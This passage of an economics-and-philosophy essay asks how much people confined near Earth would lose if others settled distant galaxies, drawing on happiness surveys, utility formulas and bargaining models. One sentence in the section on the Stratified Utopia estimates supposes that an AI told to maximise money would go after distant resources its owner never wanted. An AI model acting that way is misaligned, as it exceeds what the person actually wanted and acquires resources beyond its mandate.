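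### What the rich want and what they do with it

Millionaires can say from experience whether a few million dollars is enough. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) is based on two surveys that a research firm carried out for a large financial institution. Killingsworth's 2,129 millionaires come from the first survey. The second asked 2,026 people worth at least $1 million to rate their happiness from 1 to 10.

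Everyone who gave a score below 10 then said how much more wealth it would take to raise their score by one point. The most common answer, from 37%, was that no increase would raise it. Another 22% said they would need to double their wealth, and 18% said they would need 50% more. Donnelly and colleagues admit that "no increase" is hard to interpret. It could come from someone who has enough, or from someone who doesn't think any amount would help.

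People who scored 8 or lower and thought more money could help said how much wealth they would need to reach a 10. The most common answer was ten times as much as they had (27%), followed by five times (25%) and twice as much (23%). Ten times was the largest option, so some who chose it may have wanted more.

The answers were about the same at every level of wealth. People with more than $10 million were just as likely as people with $1 million to think they needed twice or ten times what they had. This is close to what Easterlin believed about everyone, and it is the best evidence here that the amount people think they need rises as they get richer.

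Those who did have ten times as much were hardly any happier. Average scores across the wealth groups ranged only from 7.72 to 8.03 out of 10. In the first survey, millionaires with $8 million to $14.9 million were slightly more satisfied with life than those with less than $3 million. The advantage of those with $15 million or more was smaller and could have been due to chance. Many of these people were therefore probably wrong about what a larger fortune would do for them. The loss from exclusion will look larger if it is measured by what people say they want than by how happy they turn out to be.

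Donnelly and colleagues also found that people who had earned their money were a little happier than people who had inherited or married into it. A share of a galaxy that someone received for being alive would be more like an inheritance.

Billionaires own at least a hundred times what most people in Bain and Bongiorno's survey said they wanted. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill put the total wealth of the world's billionaires at around $16 trillion. At a 5% annual return after inflation, that wealth could produce $800 billion a year without shrinking. Billionaires give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, around 6% of this possible income.

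Moorhouse and MacAskill use the figure to test a hopeful argument about the future. Each extra dollar adds less to a rich person's own comfort than the one before, but it can do about as much good for others. So we would expect people to give away a larger share as they get richer, and people who owned galaxies to give away nearly everything. The 6% figure is weak evidence that great wealth doesn't change people that much. They add that within rich countries the share people give may even fall as wealth rises, and they expect better technology to create new ways for people to spend money on themselves.

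The $800 billion is what billionaires' wealth could earn at an assumed rate. They don't necessarily consume the other 94%, because anything they don't spend or give away stays invested. At that rate, the owner of $16 billion would have to spend or give away more than $2 million a day to stop the fortune from growing. Most billionaires probably have all the houses and travel they want. They may keep the rest of their money to control a company, leave to their children, give away later, or stay ahead of other billionaires.

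Low giving is therefore compatible with both limited wants for comfort and unlimited wants for ownership. People can be comfortable using resources near home, but they could want to own or control something at any distance.

### Having more than other people

Money can give people a higher position relative to others. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested how much this matters in *Is more always better?* (1998). They asked 257 students, teachers and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between earning $50,000 a year while other people earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while other people earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the $50,000, so they were willing to give up half their possible income to be ahead of others.

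Survey respondents cared much less about how they compared with others in vacation time than in income. Years of life may be more like vacation than income, since a person can enjoy time without comparing it with anyone else's. If so, people who want very long lives, and so have the strongest claim to need more resources, might care little that others live even longer.

People's reports about their actual lives provide similar evidence. In the Chinese data behind *Income and Well-Being*, people with higher household incomes were happier and more satisfied, but people in richer counties were not, although they reported less negative emotion. The researchers suggest that hunger and cold hurt regardless of what the neighbours have, while pleasure depends more on comparison. Comparison is also one explanation for the Easterlin paradox, which *Economic development and emotional well-being* describes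 as the finding that Americans' life satisfaction showed no clear upward trend despite decades of economic growth.

All of these comparisons are between people. In a settled universe, the richest neighbours would be AI systems or digital minds millions of light years away. People might not envy a machine, but they might well envy another human who owned a thousand galaxies, even if that person also lived on Earth and never visited any of them. How much exclusion bothers people who care about rank may depend less on how much the settlers have than on whether some humans get a share and others don't.

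### What people say about space

Polls measure people's interest in space more directly than spending does. The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,329 American adults for *Americans' Views of Space* (2023). Sixty per cent said NASA should make tracking asteroids that could hit Earth a top priority, and half said the same about monitoring Earth's climate. Only 12% gave top priority to sending astronauts to the Moon, and 11% to sending them to Mars. Americans mostly seem to want a space programme that looks after Earth, which fits the idea that people's wants are local. But the question was about a government agency's current budget priorities, and someone could reasonably put asteroids first and still want humanity to reach other galaxies eventually.

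In an earlier Pew survey, from 2018, 42% of Americans said they would want to orbit Earth in a spacecraft and 58% said they wouldn't. Among those who didn't want to go, 28% said the main reason was that it would cost too much, 28% that it would be scary, and 28% that they were too old or not healthy enough. These people may still be interested in space, and a cheap, safe trip in a healthy body could change many of their minds.

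In 2019 the polling company YouGov asked people in Britain whether they would go to the Moon if their safe return was guaranteed, and about half still said no. The Moon is also the easiest case, because a traveller could be home within days, whereas anyone who left for another galaxy would never see their friends again.

People can want others to go into space without wanting to go themselves. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, ran an online survey alongside *Life 3.0*, a book about AI by its co-founder Max Tegmark. Most of those who answered a question about whether they wanted life to spread into the cosmos said yes. Respondents chose to take part, and readers of such a book are likely to care more about the subject than other people do, so the result isn't a measure of public opinion. It does show that quite a few people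 have a wish about distant galaxies that has nothing to do with using them, so the low-cost argument's second premise, that people's wants concern only Earth and its surroundings, is false for some people.

People who would be glad to see digital minds living among the stars could get what they want without owning anything or having a vote. They would lose out only if the settlers filled the galaxies with something these people didn't count as life, or with lives they thought were bad.

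None of these polls asked whether people would mind if someone else took the galaxies. A person who doesn't want to visit Mars might still object strongly to a single company owning it.

### From money to galaxies

A rough calculation shows how the amounts in Bain and Bongiorno's survey compare with the resources of the Solar System. Suppose that all 8.3 billion people had the same fortune and lived on a return of 5% a year, and that energy use rose in proportion to income, starting from a world income of about $100 trillion a year and 2.3 kilowatts per person.

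| Fortune per person | Yearly income per person | World income compared with today | Energy use per person | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | 4 times | 10 kilowatts | one part in 5 trillion |
| $10 million | $500,000 | 40 times | 95 kilowatts | one part in 500 billion |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | 400,000 times | 950 megawatts | one part in 50 million |

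At $10 million each, people would use a little less energy than O'Neill allowed for in his space habitats, and they could do so on Earth with moderate warming. The people whose wants Bain and Bongiorno call unlimited asked for $100 billion. If everyone had that much, they would have to produce nearly all their energy off the planet, but the Sun would still give off about fifty million times as much as they needed.

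The calculation leaves out things that energy can't produce. If everybody had $100 billion, nobody would be especially rich, and there would still be only one house on the best spot on the beach. Some people who chose the top prize surely wanted what $100 billion would buy in today's world, where it would make them more powerful than many governments.

Nearly everyone who answered was also thinking of a life of ordinary length. Someone who lived much longer would need a larger fortune to draw the same income, because limits on growth would lower the average return. At 5% a year, $10 million pays $500,000 a year. Sandberg and Manheim's limits on growth imply an average return of about 0.08% a year over 100,000 years, and at that rate the same income would require $625 million. Questions about money today can't show how many people want to live for as long as physics allows, which is one of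 the few wants that more stars could help satisfy.

The happiness results are even harder to extend. In the phone data, happiness rises five points between $15,000 and $250,000, or about 1.2 points for each doubling of income. Going from today's energy use to the Sun's whole output takes about 44 doublings. If happiness kept rising at the same rate, it would gain over 50 points out of 100. Going from one star to all the stars in the reachable universe would take another 68 doublings and add more than 80 points, bringing the total gain above 100. The pattern therefore has to break down somewhere, but data that stop at around $500,000 a year can't show where. If happiness stops rising before people are using the Sun's whole output, other stars would not make them any happier.

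The surveys are much more useful for the smaller question of whether most people would feel deprived if they lived very well near Earth for something like a normal lifetime. Most probably wouldn't, as long as they kept control of their own lives. The minority who chose $100 billion may well feel deprived. If a fifth of the world's population shared their attitude, that would be about 1.7 billion people, and averages can't show how much they would lose by being excluded.

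## Models of preference and what another galaxy would add

There are no data on people who own galaxies, so any estimate of what a galaxy would add to a person's life has to come from a formula. Economists use the word utility for how well an outcome satisfies someone's preferences, and they write it as a function of the person's consumption, *c*, measured here as a multiple of today's average. Formulas that give similar results for ordinary incomes can give very different results for galaxies.

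### Gains that shrink but never stop

The simplest formula with diminishing marginal utility is the logarithm, *U* = ln *c*. An extra unit adds 1/*c*, so it is worth a thousandth as much to someone who is a thousand times richer. Yet every doubling adds the same amount, 0.69, whether from one house to two or from one galaxy to two.

Suppose that a person's utility is the natural logarithm of their consumption, and that consumption rises in proportion to energy. The Sun's whole output is 2 × 10¹³ times what people use now, so using all of it would add 30.6 to utility. Going from the Sun to all 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars would add another 47.4, about one and a half times the first gain.

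The formula also implies choices that look strange. Economists assume that people pick the option with the higher average utility. A certain thousandfold increase in consumption raises utility by 6.9. A 9% chance of consuming the output of every reachable star, with a 91% chance of gaining nothing, raises average utility by 7.0. Someone with logarithmic utility should therefore choose the gamble. Hardly anyone would, which is some reason to doubt that utility stays logarithmic over such a wide range.

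### Gains with a ceiling

The logarithm belongs to a larger family of formulas, which economists call constant relative risk aversion:

*U* = (1 − *c*^(1−η)) / (η − 1)

The number η (eta) sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person gets richer. With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth a hundredth as much to someone ten times richer. As η approaches 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of consumption. Utility can grow without limit if η is 1 or less, but if η is above 1, the term *c*^(1−η) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility can never exceed 1/(η − 1).

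The table gives gains over today's consumption as a percentage of the most that any amount of wealth could add.

| η | A thousandfold increase | The Sun's whole output | Extra from all other reachable stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 7% | 26% | 28% |
| 1.1 | 50% | 95% | 4.6% |
| 1.26 | 83% | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| 1.5 | 97% | almost 100% | 0.00002% |
| 2 | 99.9% | almost 100% | practically nothing |

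At η = 1.26, a person would give up a guaranteed thousandfold increase in wealth for a chance of unlimited wealth only if that chance were better than 83%. At η = 2, it would have to be better than 99.9%.

Even at η = 2, the person always prefers more to less, so their wants are never completely satisfied. But a finite amount satisfies them almost completely, which is all the low-cost argument requires. At η = 1.01, the argument fails because the other stars could add slightly more than the Sun does.

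### What the estimates of η can support

Most research on η has a practical purpose, such as deciding how much more a government should value a dollar that goes to a poor family. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2006), in *The marginal utility of income*, compared household income with self-reported happiness in six large surveys and estimated η at about 1.2. In another version of the paper, which covers more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, the six surveys give estimates from 1.19 to 1.34. The table's value of 1.26 is near the middle of that range.

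Other methods give different estimates of η. *New estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility for the UK* (2018) puts it at 1.5, with a confidence interval that excludes 1. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of risk aversion, which equals η in this family of formulas. They found that journals tend to publish the larger estimates. After correcting for this, they put the average at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* estimates η from people's answers to hypothetical choices, and the median ranges from 0.6 to 13.2 depending on whether the choices concern risk, timing, inequality or helping others. At 0.6, utility has no ceiling, and adding all the other stars would multiply the gain from the Sun by about 170 million.

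Unfortunately for this question, several of the estimates cluster around the dividing line of 1. A government can treat 1 and 1.26 as nearly the same number, but they imply opposite answers about whether to care about galaxies.

A precise estimate wouldn't solve the problem either, because all of this evidence comes from ordinary incomes. Layard and his colleagues sorted the people in each survey into twenty income groups. Happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income across the middle eighteen, but not for the poorest and richest groups, and the researchers aren't sure why. A pattern that fails for the richest twentieth of survey respondents isn't a reliable guide to people 2 × 10¹³ times richer than average. Happiness scales also stop at 10, so answers would eventually level off even if true happiness didn't. Layard and his colleagues found some compression of answers near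 the top of the scale. It made little difference to their estimates, but it would make a very large difference over thirty more orders of magnitude.

η may also not stay constant. It could rise as people run out of things to want, or fall when new technology gives them something new to buy.

### Drexler's thousandfold expansion

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that abundance should make rivals less greedy. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* he imagines two actors dividing a fixed stock of resources, so that whatever one gains the other loses. He then lets the total grow by half, and then a thousandfold, and compares taking half of it with taking 90%. If each actor began with half of the original stock, the gains are as follows:

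| Total resources | Gain from taking half (log) | Gain from taking 90% (log) | Extra from taking 90% (log) | Extra from taking 90% (η = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.993 | 0.588 | 0.296 |
| 1,000 | 6.908 | 7.496 | 0.588 | 0.0004 |

Drexler concludes that after a thousandfold expansion, the difference between getting 50% and 90% of resources seems relatively small. With logarithmic utility, that difference is about 8% of the whole gain, compared with 59% after a 1.5-fold expansion. But the extra utility from taking 90% instead of 50% is ln 1.8, or 0.588, at every scale. An actor with logarithmic utility therefore gains exactly as much from greed as before, so Drexler needs a further assumption.

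Drexler admits this in a footnote and supplies one. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care a great deal about whether their income stayed there or rose to $200,000. They would care much less about whether a windfall raised it to $100 million or $200 million, although the logarithm treats the two differences as equal. He infers that how much a difference matters to people depends on their position when they judge it. The actors in his model make one large decision about a future expansion while they are still at the starting point.

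Drexler's example is convincing, but η = 2 would explain it too. A person with η = 2 would also care a thousand times less about the second doubling, whatever their current wealth. The two explanations differ for people who already have $100 million. With η = 2 they would hardly care about doubling it, while on Drexler's account they might care as much as anyone. The survey of millionaires supports Drexler's account, at least of what people want, because respondents at every level of wealth thought they needed several times more. If he is right, an agreement to share would have to be hard to undo, because both sides would become greedy again once they were rich.

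Drexler also mentions the risk of conflict, which supports his argument more than the footnote does. Suppose an actor who tries to take 90% and fails ends up back at the starting point. If resources are fixed, the actor loses nothing by trying. With a total of 1.5, trying is worthwhile unless the chance of failure is above 59%. With a total of 1,000, an 8% chance of failure is enough to make sharing the better choice. These results follow from ordinary logarithmic utility and don't depend on any claim about psychology.

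The loser in Drexler's model still does well, since 10% of the expanded total is 200 times what it had before. People excluded from distant space would get none of it. But if they kept the Sun, their resources would already have grown far more than a thousandfold, and on Drexler's view a second expansion would look almost worthless to them today.

### A faint wish that never fades

So far the formulas have covered only what people consume themselves. Many people also want something beyond their own comfort, and they may want as much of it as possible. Economists write the mixed case as

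*U* = ln *c* + *ax*

where *x* is the amount of resources that goes to the further aim and *a* is how much the person cares about it. They call such preferences quasilinear, since one part is linear and the rest isn't.

If *a* = 10⁻⁶, then at today's average level of consumption this person values a unit for themselves a million times as much as a unit for the aim. As their wealth grows, they spend all of it on themselves while 1/*c* is larger than *a*, that is, until they consume a million times today's average. They spend any further wealth on the aim.

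World income is about $12,000 a year per person, so a million times the average is $12 billion a year, which would require a fortune of $240 billion earning 5%. Below that income, the person behaves exactly like someone who doesn't care about the aim. We can therefore learn almost nothing about whether people have wishes this faint from how billionaires use their money.

If the person receives an equal share of the Sun's output, 2 × 10¹³ units, they keep a million units, which are worth 13.8 to them, and the rest adds 20 million through the aim. An equal share of all reachable stars would add about 8 × 10²⁷. Nearly everything this person could gain is therefore in other galaxies, even though they might never have noticed that they wanted it.

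This is the most serious problem for the claim that people's wants run out, and it doesn't depend on the exact value of *a*. If someone had an equal share of every reachable star, any *a* above about 10⁻³⁴ would be enough for some of that share to go to the aim. But the argument relies on as large an extrapolation as the happiness formulas do, because it assumes that the ten-billionth galaxy matters to the person as much as the first. Nobody has tested that. Someone who sincerely wants "as many happy lives as possible" may be thinking of billions, and might feel quite differently about going from 10³⁰ to 10³¹.

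### What people might want without limit

The obvious reasons to want a second galaxy are moral. If each additional happy life is as good as the last, a second galaxy full of them is as good as the first. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* accepts that if people deliberately decide how to use the cosmos, most of it will go to whichever preferences weaken most slowly as resources grow. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these needn't be altruistic. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies just to own them, build shrines to themselves that benefit nobody, or try to have more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival. An ideology could also produce preferences that weaken this slowly.

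People who stay on Earth would lose more on some of these aims than on others. In the formula, *x* counts the resources that go to the aim, whoever owns them, so a person who wants happy lives among the stars loses only if the settlers don't create them. A collector loses no matter what the settlers do, because a galaxy in someone else's collection is no use to them. Longer life and copies of oneself fall between these two cases. The settlers could give people both, but a biological person who wanted to outlive the Sun's fuel would have to leave Earth, and the copies would most likely be software.

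A person might instead want galaxies left as they are. Each galaxy that settlers used would then be a further loss to that person, and Earth's prosperity would not make up for it.

People who write about this on forums disagree about whether ordinary selfish wants ever run out. Some expect selfish desires to be fairly easy to satisfy once everyone is much richer, so that most spending goes to moral aims, which can absorb any amount of resources. Others reply that people today are far richer than their ancestors and still spend most of their income on themselves and their families. They expect the companies and voters of the future to mostly serve consumers, as they do now.

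The historical point is fair, but growth so far has been small on this scale. In the mixed formula with *a* = 10⁻⁶, spending on the aim stays at zero until wealth has grown a millionfold, and then all further wealth goes to it. A society could therefore get a hundred times richer without becoming any more generous, and still eventually spend almost all of its wealth on something other than comfort if it kept growing. Those who expect selfish desires to run out concede that they may be failing to imagine what very rich people would find to buy.

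### Moral views on which value levels off

Someone could also hold that goodness itself has a limit, so that after a certain point more galaxies hardly make the world better. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask which moral views imply that a "common-sense utopia" would be good enough. In this utopia, a hundred billion people at a time live free and very happy lives, war has ended, and nature on Earth has recovered.

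On a linear view, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible. It also implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-perfect universe, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Most people find that absurd, which is one of the main reasons for thinking that value has an upper limit.

An upper limit on value doesn't necessarily make the Solar System enough for people. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe is as large as leading cosmological theories suggest, then anything people do changes the total only slightly. The curve of value is almost straight over such a small change, so the view is linear in practice. For common-sense utopia to be enough, the limit has to apply to the difference humanity makes, and it has to be quite low.

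Moorhouse and MacAskill find a further difficulty. Suppose a view adds up good and bad things separately, with a limit on each, and one happy solar system is enough to get halfway to the limit for good. One miserable solar system would then get about halfway to the limit for bad, so a civilisation that filled every other reachable star system with happy people would still lose about half its value. Someone with this view has little reason to want more galaxies for good purposes, but strong reason to want a veto over what settlers do with them. If the view instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, it is easy to satisfy. But then, in a universe with a million galaxies of bliss and a million of misery, adding one pleasant solar system could make the difference between a worthless future and a great one.

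Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill, offers a reason why value would level off. It starts from the idea that a universe filled with copies of one excellent life would be missing something, even if every copy was blissful. MacAskill sorts experiences into types and counts each further experience of a type for less than the one before. In his simplest example, *x* units of wellbeing of one type have a value of *x*/(*x* + 1). One unit gives 0.5, three units give 0.75, and the value never reaches 1. There are nine types, and an experience also counts partly towards the types most similar to it. A universe with endless copies of a single experience can't exceed a value of 6, while a varied universe can get arbitrarily close to 9.

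MacAskill doesn't mean to suggest that value runs out as quickly as it does in the example. He thinks the real number of types would be at least in the trillions of trillions, and that value should rise almost linearly until near-copies become very numerous. He supposes, for illustration, that it would take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the limit for one type. Multiplying the two figures gives about 10⁶⁰ experiences. If the 78 trillion people in O'Neill's habitats each had one experience a second for a billion years, they would have about 2.5 × 10³⁰. With numbers like these, the Solar System could never come close to the limit, and another galaxy would be worth nearly as much as the first.

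The view changes which settlements are worth wanting. A billion galaxies of identical minds would add little, but biological people living near Earth would contribute kinds of experience that those minds might never have.

MacAskill's own main worry is about suffering. If its badness levels off in the same way, then adding a vast amount of one kind of suffering to a world that already contains enough of it hardly counts as bad. Adding it could even be right if that created one life barely worth living. If the badness instead adds up without limit, preventing a tiny chance of the very worst outcomes could take priority over everything else.

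### Moons, galaxies and rank

Positional goods don't fit any of these formulas, because their value depends on what other people have. A simple way to include them is

*U* = ln *c* + *b* ln(*c*/*m*)

where *m* is the consumption of the people someone compares themselves with and *b* is how much the comparison matters. If everyone becomes a thousand times richer, the second term doesn't change. Galaxies can't make people better off in rank overall, since one person's rise is another's fall.

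Solnick and Hemenway's survey gives a rough idea of *b*. Half of the respondents chose the lower salary to be ahead of others, which in this formula means their *b* must have been above 0.5.

In his January 2026 essay *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander suggests that his readers seek lasting fame instead of a moon 20% bigger than everyone else's. If humanity fills millions of galaxies, he expects an enormous number of historians to study the few people who are alive now, so even a small kindness could be famous for millions of years.

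In *Open Thread 415*, he gives the economic reasoning behind the joke. If the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 invested in shares today becomes $2.5 million. Redistributing 1% of all wealth to people with no savings could then keep them as well off as they are now. After millionfold growth, 0.0001% would be enough. He notes that Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

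This covers what people have in absolute terms, but not their rank. If everyone else became a million times richer, a person with *b* = 0.5 would need to be a hundred times richer than today to feel no worse off, and a person with *b* = 1 would need to be a thousand times richer. Alexander's 0.0001% would have to rise to 0.01% or 0.1%. He could accept this easily, because the share would still be tiny even with envy included.

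At larger scales, more depends on *b*. Suppose someone has only an equal share of the Sun, while the people they compare themselves with each have an equal share of all reachable stars. That person still feels better off than today if *b* is below about 0.65, and worse off if it is higher. Some of the people who chose the lower salary may well be above that level, and would feel worse off than today despite being much richer.

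Alexander's example of a moon that is 20% bigger is also an easy case for his argument. With *b* = 0.5, a neighbour's bigger moon lowers an envious moon owner's utility by only 0.09, about as much as losing 6% of their consumption. The gap between a moon and a galaxy with a hundred billion stars would lower it by at least 12.7, enough to cancel out the first 4,600-fold increase in the moon owner's own wealth. So it matters a great deal whether people compare themselves with other moon owners or with the man who owns the galaxy. Alexander grants that a neighbour's greater wealth might bother some people, but he replies that wealth is only one kind of status and that Malala Yousafzai and Dolly Parton have others. This helps people who can excel at something else, but not those who mind that one person has so much more than everyone else.

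Rank may also matter for reasons other than pride. A comment on *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that "Property is power", and that beyond a certain point people with more property use it to take from people with less, often legally, by paying for the laws they want. Drexler likewise says that abundance does little about the desire for power over others, and Alexander treats rule by a few oligarchs as a serious danger separate from poverty. If they are right, even a moon owner who feels no envy has a reason to care who owns the rest of the galaxy.

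## Models of bargaining over who gets which part of space

People who have no use for a galaxy can still lose out when others exclude them from it, because they could have sold their share. The value of a share of distant space to people on Earth therefore depends on who would buy it, what the buyers could offer in exchange, and what each side could do without a deal.

### Dividing space by what people want from it

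Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought give the example of a collector who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can get most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. People with different values can also make a moral trade, an exchange that each side considers an improvement by its own values. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob might start recycling if Annie stops littering.

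Their largest example covers the whole reachable universe. Most people in it have common-sense values and would be satisfied with the common-sense utopia described earlier, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible. The first group takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy. Both groups get nearly everything they want, because the utilitarians give up only one of about 20 billion galaxies, and the first group gets about 100 billion stars, though one would probably be enough for them.

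Moorhouse and MacAskill think this could work even if one group were much smaller than the other, but they don't specify what the smaller group would offer in return. If the majority owned every galaxy, the utilitarians would need to offer something else the majority wanted, such as land near Earth or useful inventions.

People might also trade because they differ in patience or attitude to risk. Someone who wants benefits within their own lifetime can sell to someone who is happy to wait. A cautious owner might sell a distant galaxy because aliens may already have settled it. Biological people near Earth would often be the sellers in both cases. They could sell before anyone reaches the galaxies. Forethought's *Better Futures* explains that most of this trade would be in claims and options that people exchange before space settlement is widespread.

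### The model in "Stratified Utopia"

The 2025 essay *Stratified Utopia* quantifies this kind of deal. It describes a possible division of space into shells around Earth, with familiar human lives in the inner shells and stranger minds farther out. The essay separates "mundane" values, such as raising children and going to parties, from "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. The same person can hold both, but the model treats them as two sides in a negotiation, here called the local side (mundane) and the far-reaching side (exotic).

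Let *x* be the share of near resources that goes to the far-reaching side, and *y* its share of distant resources. The value of the outcome to each side is:

Local side: 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)

Far-reaching side: *x* + 100*y*

The local side values all the nearby resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, and the far-reaching side has the opposite values. If they split both kinds equally, each side gets 50.5. If the local side takes everything nearby and the far-reaching side takes everything distant, each gets 100, because each has traded half of what it values at 1 for half of what it values at 100.

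Economists who want to predict or recommend a deal between two parties begin with the disagreement point, the outcome if the parties fail to agree. *Stability, Fairness and random walks* (2017) names the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions as the two main ways of choosing a deal given that point.

The Nash solution is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If the disagreement point is equal division, each side gains 49.5 from full specialisation, and the product is about 2,450. If the local side also kept a tenth of the distant resources, its gain would rise to 49.6, but the other side's would fall to 39.5 and the product to about 1,960.

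The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the best deal that gives both sides the same fraction of their maximum gain. Each side's maximum is the most it could gain without making the other worse off than at the disagreement point. Here, each maximum is just under 50 and full specialisation gives both sides 99% of it, so the two solutions result in the same deal.

### Starting with less than half

The essay assumes that the local side owns half of everything before the bargaining begins, which is a generous starting point for that side. The same two formulas give very different results from other starting points.

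| What the local side owns at the start | Value to it before a deal | After a Nash deal | After a Kalai–Smorodinsky deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everything | 50.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Half the near resources, 1% of the distant | 50.01 | 100 | 83 |
| Half the near resources, none of the distant | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| None of the near resources, 2% of the distant | 0.02 | 100 | 67 |
| All the near resources, none of the distant | 100 | 100 | 100 |
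| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If biological people own nothing, the far-reaching side already has 101, the most it could get. Any deal would leave it with less, and biological people have nothing to offer in return, so their gain from bargaining falls from 49.5 to zero.

The second and third rows show how much people who don't care about galaxies can lose by being excluded. A 1% share of the distant resources is worth only 0.01 to the local side, but under the Nash solution the local side can trade that share for the other half of the near resources. Without the share, it stays at 50, so it loses 50 points from exclusion, or 33 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. People who already own everything near Earth would lose 0.01 if they were denied the same 1%.

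The 50-point loss is probably too large, because the model assumes that half of the near resources are half as good as all of them. The essay says that a human-scale amount of resources can satisfy mundane values. Even if everyone alive were a multimillionaire, they would use only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, so people with half the Solar System would hardly miss the other half. A claim on distant space would matter far more to someone who had lost nearly everything near Earth and could trade the claim for some of what they lost. It would work as insurance only if the settlers honoured it.

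People with nothing to trade could still receive a gift. In the model, the far-reaching side would lose only 1 of its 101 points by giving away all the near resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly think that a small fraction of cosmic resources could give people with easily satisfied values nearly everything they want, and that society should aim to do this. The gift would require only mild goodwill, but the people who depended on it couldn't force the other side to give it.

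The power to veto all settlement can also be worth trading. Suppose biological people have this power and own everything near Earth, so that nobody uses the galaxies without a deal. Both formulas then give them half of the distant resources. This adds only half a point to their 100 and leaves the settlers with 50 points instead of 100. That does not count as unfair under either formula, because neither involves comparing one side's points with the other's.

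### How likely such a division is

The author of *Stratified Utopia* gives the outcome a probability of roughly 5%, which comes from multiplying four estimates:

- 75% that resources go to whoever values them most
- 50% that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division happens
- 45% that the two kinds of values still concern different resources by then
- 30% that the division lasts

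The author calls this multiplication naive and could easily be persuaded to change the numbers. The first three estimates together imply a 17% chance that such a division happens at all.

The second estimate is only 50%, partly because people might build AI systems with far-reaching aims of their own. These systems would compete for the galaxies and drive up the price. A higher price would benefit biological people who already owned claims, as long as the AIs bought the galaxies instead of taking them.

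The third estimate depends on whether people with local wants would still end up seeking distant resources. Some probably wouldn't, since a believer who cares about Mecca or the Ganges can't accept a similar place in another galaxy as a substitute. But a person with modest wants might tell an AI to make as much money as possible, and the AI would then go after distant resources that the person never wanted.

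A commenter objects that the essay starts with an attractive future and works backwards to arguments for it, which the author accepts as a fair criticism. The commenter also argues that some people's ideals are incompatible. For example, one person may see wild nature as a place of horrible suffering, while another would find life in an AI-managed environment a kind of torture. The author replies that people who worry about wild animals usually care about suffering on any scale, so distant resources would matter more to them than Earth does. The author admits that there is no good answer for someone who cares only about ending suffering on Earth, though such people seem rare. Rival claims to the same holy site are a more common problem.

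Disputes about nature may be easier to settle than the commenter thinks. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a hypothetical conflict between animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals, and deep ecologists, who want to preserve nature. If each side has an even chance of total victory, and victory is worth 100, fighting is worth 50 on average. Under a compromise, the welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the bigger animals don't depend on. If the ecologists think this is 60% as good as winning, both sides get 60 for certain. Compromise can beat fighting whenever the two sides' values aren't exact opposites.

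### What a galaxy might sell for

The value of everything people own today gives a rough upper limit on the price of a galaxy. The world's assets are worth about $500 trillion. If all 20 billion reachable galaxies were worth the same total, each would be worth $25,000. Counting only the $260 trillion of assets that people can readily invest lowers the figure to $13,000.

A forum estimate from early 2026 puts the price of a galaxy between $250 and $25,000. The lower limit is based on a guess that if buyers got all the galaxies for less than about 1% of the world's assets, a later government would probably declare the auction unfair and reverse the sales, or shoot down the buyers' probes. Both figures are for money invested in the stock market today, so the eventual price in dollars could be much higher.

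*If the stars were given out today* reaches nearly the same figure by dividing the stars in proportion to present wealth, which it puts at $450 trillion. Each dollar of wealth would get 4.4 million stars, so a person with about $22,500 would get a galaxy of 100 billion stars. If people only ever settle the Milky Way, a person with about $4,500 would get one star. These figures don't show that anyone would pay that much.

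Dividing space according to wealth would give people very unequal shares. People with more than $1 million, who make up 1.5% of the population, would get 47.5% of the stars, while the 39.5% with less than $10,000 would get 0.5%. The 26 people worth more than $50 billion would each get around five million galaxies.

An equal division would give each person about 2.4 galaxies, worth between $600 and $60,000 at the forum prices. This is a rough estimate of what someone who would have sold their share immediately would lose if excluded. The higher figure is at least six times the wealth of anyone in the poorest group.

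A smaller supply of galaxies wouldn't necessarily make a person's share less valuable. *Stratified Utopia* cites a model of expanding alien civilisations in which humanity ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If all of them together are worth at most $500 trillion, the price per galaxy is at most $5 billion with the smaller number and $17 million with the larger, but an equal share for each person is worth at most $60,000 in both cases.

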